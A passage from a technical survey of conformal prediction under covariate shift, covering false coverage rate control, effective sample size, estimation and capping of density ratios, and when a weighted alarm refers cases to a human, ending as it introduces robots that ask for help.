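Pooling does best here, but its guarantee is weak. A pooled sample contains exactly 100 examples from each source, whereas independent draws from the mixture would give varying numbers. The theorem's coverage guarantee is therefore reduced by the total variation distance between the two kinds of sample. Almost all inputs from the first source are below zero and almost all from the second are above it, so the pooled sample nearly always has between 99 and 101 inputs below zero. With 200 independent draws, that would happen only 17% of the time. The distance is therefore at least 0.8, which reduces a 90% guarantee to 10% or less. Actual overall coverage was 91%, far above that guarantee, so the support for pooling comes mainly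 from simulations.

Selective Bonferroni has a full guarantee on overall coverage, but its guarantee on the kept cases is still only 1 − α/s. Its stricter target for each source also makes intervals longer and alarms more frequent. Adding sources can even reduce the share of finite intervals, which fell from 54% to 44% in simulations with ten strongly correlated features when the limit rose from one source to three.

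Choosing the shortest interval carries no coverage guarantee, because an interval that is short by chance is more likely to miss the true value. With three to ten sources, overall coverage fell to between 81% and 85%.

### Controlling errors among the answers that count

Another line of work applies the error target only to the cases in which the software gives a useful answer. The user first defines which sets are informative, for example those with at most two diagnoses. The software reports only informative sets and refers the other patients to a human. This approach aims to limit the false coverage rate, the expected share of reported sets that miss the true answer.

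Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024) proposed the first procedures with this guarantee for informative sets in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*. The simpler one, InfoSP, finds the smallest permitted error at which each case's set would be informative. It then selects cases with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard multiple-testing rule, and rebuilds their sets with the target error multiplied by the share selected. If it selects 300 of 500 cases with a 5% target, it builds their sets with a 3% target. InfoSP applies the stricter-target remedy but finds the balance automatically. It has the same drawback, since selecting few cases makes the sets large.

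Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, choose the cases and their sets together. Their program values each possible set by

(probability that it is right)/(its size) + μ × (probability that it is right − (1 − α)),

where μ, unrelated to the μ of the simulation, determines how heavily errors count. It picks the set with the highest value and reports it if that value is positive. Suppose the model gives mole, wart and melanoma probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, only sets of one or two diagnoses are informative, and the target is 90%. The program reports "mole" for μ below 1/3 and "mole, wart" for μ from 1/3 up to 4. From 4 on it refers the patient.

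The program increases μ from zero until the estimated error rate among reported sets is at most α. It estimates this rate by applying the same rule to the calibration examples, which have known answers. Solomon and colleagues prove that the false coverage rate is then at most α for samples of any size, even if the model's probabilities are wrong. The proof requires that a case's set never loses an answer as μ increases.

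In simulations with ten classes and a 5% target error rate, ordinary conformal sets filtered for informativeness exceeded the target under a wide range of conditions. The new procedure stayed at or below 5% and gave more useful answers than InfoSP. On a standard set of small photographs, though, the filtered conformal sets happened to meet their 10% target.

These procedures have two drawbacks for the clinic. They assume that calibration and new cases come from the same distribution, which rules out the covariate shift that triggers the alarm, and they need a batch of new cases. For a single patient, the false coverage rate is the probability that the software answers and is wrong. Weighted conformal prediction already keeps that probability below α, but the error rate among the kept cases can still exceed α. Solomon and colleagues offer a version for patients who arrive one at a time, but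 for finite samples they prove only the weaker guarantee, which limits the probability of answering and being wrong. In their simulations, this version performed almost the same as the batch version.

Researchers have begun to extend this kind of control to shifted inputs. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026), by Bai and Jin, uses e-values to decide which predictions to trust while limiting the risk among them. Bai and Jin write that its principles extend readily to covariate shift. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) fixes the size of the set in advance and uses weighted e-values to report how much confidence the data support. The clinic would then always get a short list of diagnoses, but it would have to decide how low the confidence must be before it calls the dermatologist.

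## Effective sample size and sets that rest on very few examples

Some of the cases the system keeps have prediction sets whose size depends almost entirely on one or two calibration examples. The alarm can't detect this, because it ignores how the calibration examples share their weight. The usual measure of how evenly they share it is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ))² / (w(x₁)² + … + w(xₙ)²).

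The effective sample size is n if all the weights are equal, and close to 1 if one example has nearly all the weight. The clinic's nine calibration photographs, eight with a weight of 5/9 and one with a weight of 5, have an effective sample size of 3.2.

In large samples the formula approaches n/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (w(x) − 1)² over the source. 1 + χ² is also the average density ratio among new inputs. Half of the clinic's new photographs have a ratio of 5/9 and half have a ratio of 5, so the average is about 2.8. The 1,000 calibration photographs are therefore equivalent to about 360 equally weighted ones.

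The formula for effective sample size comes from importance sampling. If a quantity is unrelated to the weights, its weighted average over the sample varies about as much as a plain average over that many examples. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) treats a small effective sample size as a sign that the sample may need to be larger. But Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, argue that the derivation uses so many approximations that the formula is hard to defend even as a reasonable approximation.

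### The airfoil experiment

For prediction sets, the best-known test of the formula is the airfoil experiment of Tibshirani and colleagues. Weighting by the true ratio raised average coverage under shift from 82.2% to 90.8%. In each random split, they fitted a linear regression on a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter (about 375 recordings) and tested on the rest. They created the shift by resampling the test recordings with probabilities that depended on two of the five input features.

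Weighting restored average coverage, but coverage now varied more from split to split than it had without a shift. To find out why, the researchers computed each split's effective sample size, drew that many calibration recordings at random, and ran the ordinary method with them on unshifted test data. The spread of coverage closely matched that of the weighted method, so the smaller effective sample explained the extra variation.

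The weighted intervals were longer than those in the comparison run because the regression had learned from the old mix of recordings and fitted the new mix less well. Effective sample size didn't explain the difference in length. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2024) reuses the airfoil design for methods that predict a whole distribution, and also describes weighting as making coverage more variable.

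### Two samples on which the measures disagree

Suppose the target is 90%, and 99 calibration photographs have a weight of 1 while one has a weight of 900. A new photograph with a weight of 5 has only 0.5% of the total weight, so the set is finite and the alarm does not go off. But the effective sample size is 1.2. The threshold has to cover 90% of the total weight, which requires including the heavy photograph, so it equals that photograph's score unless the score is among the lowest few. If scores are unrelated to weights, sets like this contain the true answer only about half the time.

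Now suppose all 100 calibration photographs have a weight of 1, and the new one has a weight of 12. The effective sample size is 100, the highest possible. But the new photograph has 12/112, or 10.7%, of the total weight, so the alarm goes off and the set contains every answer.

The effective sample size describes the whole calibration sample, and the test weight describes a single input. The effective sample size is never less than the total calibration weight divided by the largest calibration weight. So if the effective sample size is below (1 − α)/α, which is 9 for a 90% target and 19 for a 95% target, any new input at least as heavy as the heaviest calibration example sets off the alarm. In the first sample, a second photograph with a weight of 900 would have 47% of the total, including its own weight. A high effective sample size doesn't prevent alarms for inputs heavier than anything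 in the sample.

Lawal and colleagues' engineering tests show both patterns. This table gives the effective sample size and the share of new inputs deferred for the five datasets where the severely shifted inputs all fell outside the old range.

| Dataset | Effective size, moderate shift | Deferred | Effective size, severe shift | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht resistance | 7 | 76% | 10 | 100% |
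| Heating load of buildings | 12 | 54% | 47 | 100% |
| Concrete strength | 38 | 26% | 60 | 97% |
| Ship's gas turbine | 130 | 0% | 86 | 100% |
| Power plant output | 172 | 0% | 46 | 95% |

Under moderate shifts, the method defers more often when the effective sample size is smaller. Even without any shift, the yacht data had an effective sample size of only 19, and the method deferred 31% of cases. This pattern doesn't hold under severe shifts. The turbine data, for example, still had an effective sample size of 86, which seems adequate, even though every new input lay beyond the speeds in the calibration data.

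The effective sample size can also be highest when the calibration sample contains none of the inputs that are much more common under the new conditions. In the earlier lamplight example, one source photograph in 1,000 is lamplit and has a density ratio of 200. A calibration sample of 500 with no lamplit photographs has equal weights, so its effective sample size is 500. With one lamplit photograph, the effective sample size falls to 9, even though the sample is more informative about the new conditions. Engineers can avoid this problem by dividing n by the average density ratio among unlabelled new inputs instead of using the calibration weights. Here that average is about 41, which gives an effective sample size of 12 whether or not the sample includes a lamplit photograph.

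### Coverage for the sample one actually has

A clinic's true coverage depends on the calibration sample it happens to draw. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* studies how much coverage varies for the version with a common threshold. In its simulations with 2,000 examples and a 95% target, the plain weighted threshold gave coverage below 95% for about half of the calibration samples.

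For large samples and bounded ratios, the paper gives the variance of this coverage as

(α²(1 + χ²) + (1 − 2α)T)/n,

where T is the average, over all new inputs, of the density ratio when the set misses the true answer and zero when it doesn't. If the ratio has nothing to do with the scores, the formula simplifies to α(1 − α)(1 + χ²)/n. This is the variance that an unweighted sample of the effective size would have, which is consistent with the airfoil result.

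If the misses fall mainly on the most shifted inputs, T is larger and the effective sample size is too high. At worst, the set misses the share α of new inputs with the highest ratios, and T is α times their average ratio. For the rare subgroup discussed earlier, 1 + χ² is only 1.2, but the average ratio over the most shifted 5% of new inputs is 5.2, so the variance can be about four times what the effective sample size implies. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) likewise notes that, in importance sampling generally, the effective sample size can't fully describe how accurate the answer to a particular question will be.

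To turn this into a guarantee, the engineers raise the coverage target by a safety margin γ. The proof uses a fixed score q, the true 1 − α quantile under the new conditions. Coverage can fall below 1 − α only if the threshold is below q, and this can happen only if the calibration scores below q hold at least 1 − α + γ of the calibration weight. Their expected share is at most about 1 − α, so the actual share must exceed its expected value by at least γ. A single inequality for sums of independent terms bounds the probability of such a deviation.

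Earlier guarantees depended on B, the largest possible ratio. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi and Xiang, 2024) derives one that also contains an unspecified constant, so engineers couldn't use it to calculate a margin. Using B is too pessimistic because it treats every missed input as if it had the highest ratio. In the subgroup example, B is 21, so a sample of 2,100 would count as 100, although the shift affects only about 1% of new inputs. With the average ratio over the most shifted 5%, the same sample counts as about 400. B still appears in the new bound, but only in terms that shrink faster as the sample grows.

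There is also a limit on how far any method can improve on this. For any rule that sets one threshold for all inputs, and a large enough sample, some distribution of scores makes coverage differ from the target by at least

0.18 × √(α(1 − α)(1 + χ²)/n)

with probability at least 1/4. The effective sample size n/(1 + χ²) therefore appears in a proven limit as well as in a rule of thumb. The constant is small, though. At the clinic, with an 80% target and 1,000 photographs, the limit is about 0.4 percentage points, while the standard deviation is about 2.1 points if scores and ratios are unrelated. It remains an open question whether some other method could avoid the extra variance that arises when the misses fall on the most shifted inputs.

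In a follow-up, Pournaderi proves that the error of the weighted score distribution shrinks like 1/√n exactly when χ² is finite, however large the largest ratio is. When χ² is infinite, the error can shrink much more slowly. For example, if the chance of a ratio above t falls roughly like t^(−1.5), and the scores of inputs with very high ratios meet a further condition, halving the error takes about eight times as much data instead of four.

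### Full sets caused by the safety margin

If the safety margin reaches α, every prediction set is all-inclusive, even for ordinary inputs. The number of examples needed to keep the margin below α depends on the inequality used to compute it.

In the earlier example, with no ratio above 4 and at least 95% coverage for 95% of calibration samples, about 1,100 examples were enough. That figure comes from Bernstein's inequality, which uses the fact that misses are rare, so most examples' contributions vary little. Under Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of each contribution, the requirement rises to 9,600. With 5,000 examples, a threshold based on Hoeffding's inequality would therefore put all three diagnoses in every patient's set, while Bernstein's inequality would allow a finite threshold from the same photographs.

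A third method needs even fewer examples. In *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2021) keep each calibration example with probability w(x)/B, so that the kept examples form an ordinary sample from the new conditions. They then choose the threshold with an exact formula for the number of misses. The same guarantee requires at least 59 kept examples, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. With B = 4, a sample of about 240 yields that many on average. If too few are kept, no finite threshold qualifies, and the method returns the set of all answers, which Park and colleagues call "uninformative". Because the selection is random, the same calibration photographs could give full sets on one run and smaller ones on the next.

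The choice of bound also matters on real data. *Sharp training-conditional coverage* applied artificial shifts with known ratios to four datasets (wine quality, abalone, concrete and a power plant). The largest ratios ranged from 7 to 58, and the aim was 90% coverage for 95% of calibration samples. A Bernstein margin calculated from the largest ratio produced only all-inclusive sets on three of the four datasets. A margin that used the average over the most shifted inputs produced finite intervals on all four, but these were 12% to 104% wider than intervals without a margin.

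Even when the engineers know the ratio for every input, they may have to estimate its averages from unlabelled data. In the subgroup example with 5,000 calibration examples, the tightest uncapped margin makes intervals 10% wider if the averages are exact, 13% wider if they are estimated from a million unlabelled source inputs, and 29% wider if they are estimated from 10,000. Half of the 10,000 inputs go towards choosing the method's settings, and the other half contain only 2.5 members of the subgroup on average.

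If a system that keeps the test weight uses the same margin, its alarm goes off when the test weight exceeds α − γ instead of α. With ratios of at most 4 and the Bernstein margin, every input sets off the alarm when there are fewer than about 1,100 examples. If the calibration weights average 1, only the most shifted inputs set it off between about 1,100 and 1,200 examples, and no input does with more than that. Whether the alarm goes off therefore depends on the input only in this narrow range. Without the margin, an input with a ratio of 4 sets off the alarm only if there are fewer than 76 examples.

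### What a minimum effective size would add

Requiring a minimum effective size would catch the first of the two contrasting samples, where one photograph sets the threshold and the alarm does not go off. If scores and ratios are unrelated, the standard deviation of coverage is about √(α(1 − α)/effective size). For a 90% target, that is 3 percentage points at an effective size of 100 and 1 point at 900. A cautious engineer would also divide n by the average ratio over the most shifted share α of new inputs, since misses may be concentrated there.

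But the effective size is the same for every new input, so a clinic that sets a minimum can only use the software or refer everyone. A minimum is therefore more useful as a check before launch than as a rule for individual patients. In the engineering tests, a minimum of 50 would have allowed the method on the concrete and turbine data under severe shift, where nearly every input needed deferring. It would also have ruled the method out for the concrete, heating and yacht data under moderate shift, where the method still covered at least 90% of the cases it kept.

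Meeting a minimum effective sample size can also take far more labelled data than making the alarm rare. The latter depends mainly on exp(D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from earlier, but in *Importance Sampling* (2015) the number of examples needed for accurate estimates grows linearly with χ². *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) notes that 1 + χ² is never less than exp(D), and it can be much larger. In the simulation with the calibration curve centred on 6, exp(D) is 7.4 and 1 + χ² is 55. With 1,000 calibration examples, about 9% of new inputs trigger the alarm, but n/(1 + χ²) is only 18. Raising it to 100 would take about 5,500 labelled examples.

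Fixing the deferred region in advance can raise the effective size without new labels. In the first contrasting sample, setting the weight of the 900-weight photograph to zero raises the effective size from 1.2 to 99. The threshold for the new photograph with a weight of 5 is then the 94th smallest of 99 scores, instead of one photograph's score. This adds few referrals, because new photographs with a weight of 900 would have set off the alarm anyway. But the engineers must fix the region before they see which photograph dominates the sample.

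## What happens when the density ratio is estimated

Average coverage often holds even with a rough estimate of the density ratio. The signal to ask a human is more sensitive to estimation error because it depends on the ratio at one particular input, and the signal matters most where that ratio is high and old examples are scarce.

### Weights from a classifier

The usual way to estimate the density ratio is to train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, as Qiu and colleagues do. If an accurate classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the odds p/(1 − p) are proportional to the density ratio. The weights need to be right only up to a constant factor, so Tibshirani and colleagues use the odds as the weights.

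They tried two classifiers in their airfoil experiment. Logistic regression assumes that the logarithm of the odds is a linear function of the features, which was exactly right because they had created the shift that way. A random forest averages the votes of many decision trees and makes no such assumption. With a 90% target, average coverage was 91.0% for both, and it varied only slightly more between splits than with the true ratio. The forest's intervals varied more in length and were sometimes much longer. When there was no shift, logistic regression gave nearly the same results as no weighting, while the forest made coverage and length a little more variable.

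These figures don't show how often the method returned an infinite interval, which is the signal to ask a human. An infinite interval counts as covering the true value, and the reported lengths are medians over each test set, which stay finite unless about half of the intervals are infinite.

The researchers also trained each classifier on the same calibration and test inputs that it weighted, so the earlier limit on false alarms doesn't apply. Suppose a very flexible classifier memorized both sets, giving every calibration input a 1% probability of being new and every test input 99%. The odds for the roughly 375 calibration inputs used here would add up to 3.8, compared with 99 for a single test input. Each test input would then have 96% of the total weight and set off the alarm, even if nothing had shifted. The forest was probably nowhere near this bad, since its typical intervals had reasonable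 lengths.

### Inputs far from the data

Far from the training data, the weight depends mostly on the type of classifier. Suppose the clinic's engineers use a single feature, brightness (x). It follows a bell curve centred on 0 in the old photographs and on 1 in the new ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The true ratio is exp(x − 0.5), and logistic regression will recover it, given enough data. With 1,000 calibration photographs and a 90% target, the alarm goes off when x is above about 5.2.

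A nearly black photograph with x = −8 is unlike anything in either group. Its ratio is about 0.0002, so its test weight is practically zero and its threshold is the lowest the method ever uses. The clinic therefore gives it a small prediction set, while it refers the overexposed photograph to the dermatologist. The same happens when there are many features, because the log odds rise in one direction and fall in the opposite one.

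The effect of an error in the fitted slope also grows exponentially with distance. If the estimated slope is 1.2 instead of 1, the estimated ratio is too large by a factor of 2.7 at x = 5 and 7.4 at x = 10.

A forest, by contrast, gives the same prediction to every input beyond the last split, because decision trees split a feature only at values within the range of the training data. The black photograph would get the same weight as the darkest photographs in the training data. If every tree classifies the brightest photographs as new, their estimated probability of being new is exactly 1 and the odds are infinite, however close those photographs are to ordinary ones.

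A picture of the carpet gets whatever weight the fitted formula or the nearest branch of each tree gives it. If that weight is low, it looks the same as the low weight of a familiar photograph.

### Fitting the ratio by least squares

Engineers can also estimate the ratio directly. Least-squares importance fitting searches a chosen class of functions for the w that minimizes

½ × (average of w(x)² over old inputs) − (average of w(x) over new inputs).

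Apart from a constant, this is half the average squared difference between w and the true ratio over the old inputs. Expanding the square gives a term that multiplies w by the true ratio, and the average of that product over old inputs equals the average of w over new inputs. The engineers can therefore minimize the squared error without knowing the true ratio. At the clinic, the error is smallest when w equals the true ratios, which are 5/9 for sharp photographs and 5 for blurred ones.

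If a group appears in the new sample but not in the old one, the first average places no limit on its weight. Raising the weight always improves the fit, so the estimate is the largest weight that the class allows. This is useful for the alarm, which should go off for such a group, but it can make coverage very unstable. If a group appears in neither sample, the data don't determine its weight.

The choice of model class matters more as the number of features grows. In simulations with five features, *Sharp training-conditional coverage* compared a logistic regression of the correct form with a kernel estimate, which averages over nearby inputs. The logistic regression was accurate enough to give 95% coverage on 95% of calibration samples, but the kernel estimate was not, mainly because it greatly overestimated the largest ratios.

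### What a cap does to the alarm

In about 2% of cases in the airfoil experiment, the forest gave a probability of exactly 1, and the infinite weights caused numerical problems. Tibshirani and colleagues explain in a footnote that they therefore took the common precaution of keeping the forest's probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, which limited the odds to at most 99.

Whether this cap disables the alarm depends on the number of unlabelled new inputs, m. If a classifier is trained on the n calibration inputs and m new ones, and its probabilities are accurate, its odds that an input is new equal m/n times the density ratio. The ratio averages 1 over old inputs, so the odds of the n calibration inputs add up to about m. With a 90% target, the alarm therefore goes off when a new input's odds exceed about m/9, regardless of n. The table shows the probability of being new that the classifier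 must assign to an input to set off the alarm.

| Unlabelled new inputs | Probability needed, 90% target | Probability needed, 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| 188 | 95.4% | 90.8% |
| 500 | 98.2% | 96.3% |
| 890 | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| 5,000 | 99.8% | 99.6% |

The airfoil experiment had about 188 new inputs in each split, so the cap still allowed alarms. A recording with capped odds of 99 would have had about 99/(99 + 188), or 34%, of the weight. But with a 90% target and more than about 890 new inputs, no input can set off the alarm, however strange it is. A clinic that left the cap at 0.99 could therefore disable its alarm by collecting more unlabelled photographs.

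Engineers can avoid this by raising the cap as m grows. For example, a maximum probability of 1 − 1/m allows odds of about m and a test weight of about 50%. The alarm would then depend on very small differences between probabilities. With 5,000 new inputs and a 90% target, a probability of 99.8% gives odds of 499 and no alarm, while 99.9% gives odds of 999 and an alarm. Checking whether a classifier is this accurate takes thousands of inputs with such predictions, since only one or two in every 1,000 should be old.

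### Why a small average error is not enough

Lei and Candès (2021) give a simple limit on how much coverage a wrong ratio can cost. If ŵ is the estimate, scaled to average 1 over old inputs, then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½ × (average of |ŵ(x) − w(x)| over old inputs).

The estimated ratio is the correct ratio for some other target distribution, and the coverage theorem holds for that distribution. The total variation distance between that distribution and the real one is half the average error in the estimated ratio. The probability of any event, including a miss, can differ between the two distributions by at most this distance.

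Suppose the clinic's engineers estimate a ratio of 4 instead of 5 for blurred photographs, and 0.67 instead of 0.56 for sharp ones. These weights would be correct if 40% of the service's photographs were blurred, but the true figure is 50%. The distance is 0.1, so coverage is at most 10 percentage points below the target.

The average is taken over old inputs, where the most unfamiliar kinds rarely appear. Suppose a skin condition appears in one in 10,000 old photographs and 2% of new ones, so its density ratio is 200. If the engineers miss it and use a ratio of 1 for every photograph, the bound limits the loss of coverage to 2 points, which many clinics would accept. But with 1,000 calibration photographs, there is a 90% chance that none shows the condition. The true ratio would give an all-inclusive set to every new patient who has the condition, while the estimated ratio would give it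 to none of them.

Coverage can be exactly right even when the alarm is entirely wrong. *Sharp training-conditional coverage* proves that an error in the ratio affects coverage only to the extent that the error is related to the scores. If the clinic's model has the same scores on blurred and sharp photographs, an engineer who ignores the shift and uses no weights still gets the correct coverage. But a blurred photograph then no longer gets the large weight that made it set off the alarm.

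The engineers also can't find the error by examining the labelled calibration data and the estimated weights because, as the same paper points out, these are identical whether the real target is the intended one or the one that the wrong weights describe. Only a comparison with the new inputs could reveal the difference.

### A tiny region with a huge ratio

Wang and Goel show how badly coverage can fail when the ratio is very large in a small region. In their example, old inputs are spread evenly over a cube. New inputs are too, except that an extra share of them comes from a smaller cube in one corner (called a ball in the paper because of how it measures distance). The score is the input's largest coordinate, regardless of the answer, so scores are lowest inside the smaller cube.

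Suppose the region holds one in a million old inputs and receives an extra 10% of new ones. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the ratio is about 100,000 inside the region and 0.9 outside. With 10,000 calibration examples, there is a 1% chance that one lies in the region. That example has 92% of the calibration weight, so with a 90% target its score alone determines the threshold for ordinary inputs. Every score outside the region is higher, so the sets there are empty. Coverage falls to about 10%, even though the engineers know the true ratio.

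The alarm would not go off for most of these failures. A new input from the region sets it off because it has 48% of the total weight, but the 90% of inputs that get empty sets do not, because their own weight is almost zero.

Suppose the ratio is estimated from 10,000 unlabelled examples of each kind. The old sample will almost certainly contain no inputs from the region, while the new sample will almost certainly contain some. Least-squares fitting then chooses the largest weight that Wang and Goel's class allows, which is a ratio of one million inside the region and zero elsewhere, as though all new inputs came from the region. Half the average error in the ratio is then about 0.9, so Lei and Candès's bound guarantees almost no coverage. Wang and Goel prove that this kind of failure has a probability of at least 23% for any sample size from 10 to just under a million.

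### Capping the ratio while fitting it

Wang and Goel propose capping every candidate ratio at a level B before fitting. The method looks for the best capped ratio instead of fitting an uncapped one and trimming it afterwards. The amount of unlabelled data it needs depends on the cap and the complexity of the class of candidate ratios, however large the true ratio gets. In their bound, the number of old inputs grows with up to the fourth power of the cap for classes of modest complexity, so doubling the cap may take 16 times as many.

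The method raises the coverage target to make up for the weight that the cap removes. The engineers can estimate this missing weight by averaging the fitted ratio over unlabelled old inputs and subtracting the result from 1, which is the average of the true ratio. They also add a small margin for estimation error.

Suppose the small region receives an extra 5% of new inputs and the cap is 5. The capped ratio averages about 0.95, so a 90% target rises to just over 95%. Wang and Goel prove that average coverage is then at least 90%, provided the class contains the true ratio. If it doesn't, coverage may fall below 90% by an amount that can't be determined from the data.

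Coverage also has a proven upper limit, so the method can't meet its target simply by returning enormous sets. For most large enough calibration samples, coverage exceeds the original target by at most twice the bias plus a margin. If the original target is 90% and the bias is 1 percentage point, coverage lies between 90% and 92%, apart from that margin.

The correction doesn't identify the inputs that caused the problem. In the example with the extra 5%, the true ratio inside the region is about 50,000, so the original alarm would go off for every new input there, but with a ratio of 5 it would go off for none of them. As with the rare subgroup earlier, the model could be wrong about all of these inputs and the clinic would still meet its guarantee.

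If the region receives an extra 10% of new inputs, the bias is almost the entire error budget. Adding the margin pushes the coverage target above 100%, so every input gets an all-inclusive set. Their example with a ratio of 1/(2√x), where the bias is 1/(4B), shows how abrupt this change is. Suppose the engineers have 1,000 calibration examples, aim for 90% coverage and add the test weight back to the method. Even without the margin, a cap below 2.5 makes every input's set all-inclusive, while a cap above about 2.6 makes none of them all-inclusive. Without a cap, the alarm would pick out the 0.45% of new inputs with the highest ratios.

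Wang and Goel's own version omits the test weight, so it doesn't use all-inclusive sets as a signal to ask a human. The design is reasonable for their aim, which is stable coverage.

### Wildlife cameras and other tests

The main experiment used iWildCam, a collection of 203,029 photographs from wildlife cameras around the world. The task was to identify which of 182 species a photograph shows. In each of 30 trials, Wang and Goel drew 20 camera locations from the training data and 20 from a test set with entirely different locations. They used half of the photographs from the test locations for fitting, without their labels, and measured coverage on the other half. The target coverage was 80%.

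Ordinary conformal prediction had average coverage well below the 80% target. Average coverage was close to the target for weighted conformal prediction with uncapped least-squares weights, the capped method, and an approach based on quantile regression. The capped method's coverage varied least between trials.

Coverage stayed near 80% for smaller caps but fell significantly below it for caps of 40 and 80. Large weights could contribute to this drop by making the threshold unstable, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the uncapped version averaged close to 80%. Covariate shift may also hold only approximately here, since identical-looking blurred photographs of a spotted cat suggest different species in different parts of the world.

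In a test on crime rates in 1,994 American communities, low caps sometimes led to undercoverage. Wang and Goel calibrated on communities where a given racial group's share of the population was at or below the median, and tested on the rest. When that group was Hispanic or Asian residents, the capped method's coverage was stable and near its 80% target, while results with the uncapped weights varied widely. When it was Black residents, every method undercovered badly except the uncapped weights and the capped method with high caps. They suggest that their class of ratios may not have captured this shift. Engineers would need labelled data from the new conditions to tell whether a low cap was causing undercoverage.

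One way to choose the cap without new labels is to add a penalty that grows with the cap and shrinks with the sample size. In simulations with 200 features, a single penalty strength picked good caps at all the sample sizes tested, from 50 to 500. The best cap rose with the sample size, but that would not necessarily keep the alarm able to go off. Wang and Goel's theory suggests a cap that grows roughly with the fourth root of the unlabelled sample size, for classes of modest complexity. If all the samples become 16 times larger, that cap doubles, while the ratio needed to set off the alarm rises 16-fold.

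None of these experiments measured whether the weights identified the right individual inputs. Good average coverage at new locations is useful, but a biologist cannot tell from it which photographs to check by hand.

### Ranges instead of single estimates

The ratio for a small group of inputs is hard to estimate, and a single estimate doesn't show how uncertain it is. Park and colleagues therefore use a range. They sort inputs into ten bins by a classifier's estimate of the ratio, then count the old and new inputs in each bin. Standard confidence intervals for the bin's share of all old inputs and its share of all new inputs give a lower and an upper limit for the ratio. The method builds the prediction sets for the worst case within these limits, giving high weights to the calibration examples that a set would miss and low weights to those it would cover.

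They tested this on two collections of altered photographs with 1,000 possible classes. One contained adversarial images, which are changed slightly to fool a classifier, and the other contained images with noise, blur and similar defects. They aimed for an error rate of at most 10% with very high confidence, using 20,000 calibration examples. The table gives the average number of classes per prediction set.

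| How the ratio was estimated | Adversarial images | Images with defects |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the classifier | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One estimate per bin | 7.8 | 15.9 |
| A range per bin | 13.9 | 35.8 |

With the classifier's own density-ratio estimates, every set contained all 1,000 classes. Park and colleagues think this is probably because the estimates were poorly calibrated. Their method keeps about one in every B calibration examples, where B is the largest ratio, and it needs to keep at least 110 at this confidence level. An estimate of B above about 180 would usually leave too few. One extreme estimate can therefore produce full sets for every photograph, including ordinary ones.

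The single estimate per bin gave the smallest sets here, but its error exceeded the 10% limit on three of seven shifts in another image collection. The version with ranges stayed below the limit on all nine shifts.

*Sharp training-conditional coverage* applies the same idea to the weighted quantile. At each possible threshold, it weights calibration scores at or below the threshold by their lower limits and scores above it by their upper limits. If the ranges contain the true ratios, the resulting threshold is never lower than the one from the true ratio. The engineers can also calculate a limit on how much higher it is. If the total width of the ranges is 2% of the sum of the lower limits, the new threshold is no higher than the one the true ratio would give with a target 4 percentage points higher.

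Both methods still use one threshold for all inputs, and neither paper proposes an alarm for individual inputs. But engineers could build a cautious alarm from the ranges by giving the new input its upper limit and the calibration examples their lower limits. The alarm would refer the case to a human if the resulting test weight exceeded α.

Suppose the clinic sets aside 1,000 old and 1,000 new photographs for estimating ratios, and 20 of the new ones show tattooed skin. The table shows what happens for different numbers of old photographs with tattooed skin. The calculations use 95% confidence intervals for each share, 1,000 calibration photographs and a 90% target.

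| Tattooed old photographs | Estimated ratio | Range | Ordinary alarm | Cautious alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 3.3 to infinity | yes | yes |
| 1 | 20 | 2.2 to about 1,200 | no | yes |
| 2 | 10 | 1.7 to about 130 | no | yes |
| 3 | 6.7 | 1.4 to about 50 | no | no |

Whether the ordinary alarm goes off depends on whether the old sample includes even one tattooed photograph. The cautious alarm keeps going off until there are enough examples to rule out a very high density ratio.

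With this caution, the earlier limit on false alarms no longer applies, because it requires the same weight function for the new input and the calibration examples. The engineers would have to measure the false-alarm rate on separate old photographs. Dividing the photographs into bins that are too narrow would also leave few examples in each, which would send almost everyone to the dermatologist.

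How engineers define the bins determines whether the cautious alarm can detect inputs unlike both samples. If the bins are regions of the input space, a picture of the carpet may fall in one with no examples, where the upper limit is infinite. If the bins are based on the classifier's estimate, as in the experiments of Park and colleagues, the picture goes into the bin that matches its estimate, which may contain thousands of ordinary photographs. Park and colleagues use the classifier because the number of regions needed to divide the input space reliably grows exponentially with the number of features.

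### Separate ratios for the sets and the alarm

A cap keeps the threshold from depending on one or two examples, but it loses some accuracy on rare inputs. It also removes the evidence that those inputs are unusual, which the clinic needs to decide whom to refer.

The clinic could build its prediction sets with a capped ratio and use an uncapped ratio, or the upper limit of a range, to decide whom to refer. The extra referrals can't reduce overall coverage, but like those from the original alarm, they can raise the error rate among the cases the clinic keeps.

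The greater risk is an estimate that is too low, because it can keep the alarm from going off when it should, and the alarm's only general guarantee limits false alarms. To test for this before launch, the engineers could remove a kind of photograph they know well, such as lamplit ones, from the old data but keep it in the new. They would then estimate the ratio again and count how many lamplit photographs set off the alarm. A low count would show that the estimator can miss a kind of input that is absent from the calibration data. A high count would be encouraging, but only for changes that resemble the one they tested.

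## Experiments with robots and people that rely on prediction sets

Several research groups have built systems that use a prediction set to decide when to ask a person. These systems use ordinary conformal prediction or a version that learns from corrections, so a large set reflects the model's uncertainty or its recent mistakes, whereas the alarm reflects a shortage of relevant calibration data. The experiments still show how often such systems ask for help and how people use the sets they are given.

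### A robot that asks when several options remain

KnowNo, an early example from *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), used a language model to plan a robot's next step. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which of the five is right.

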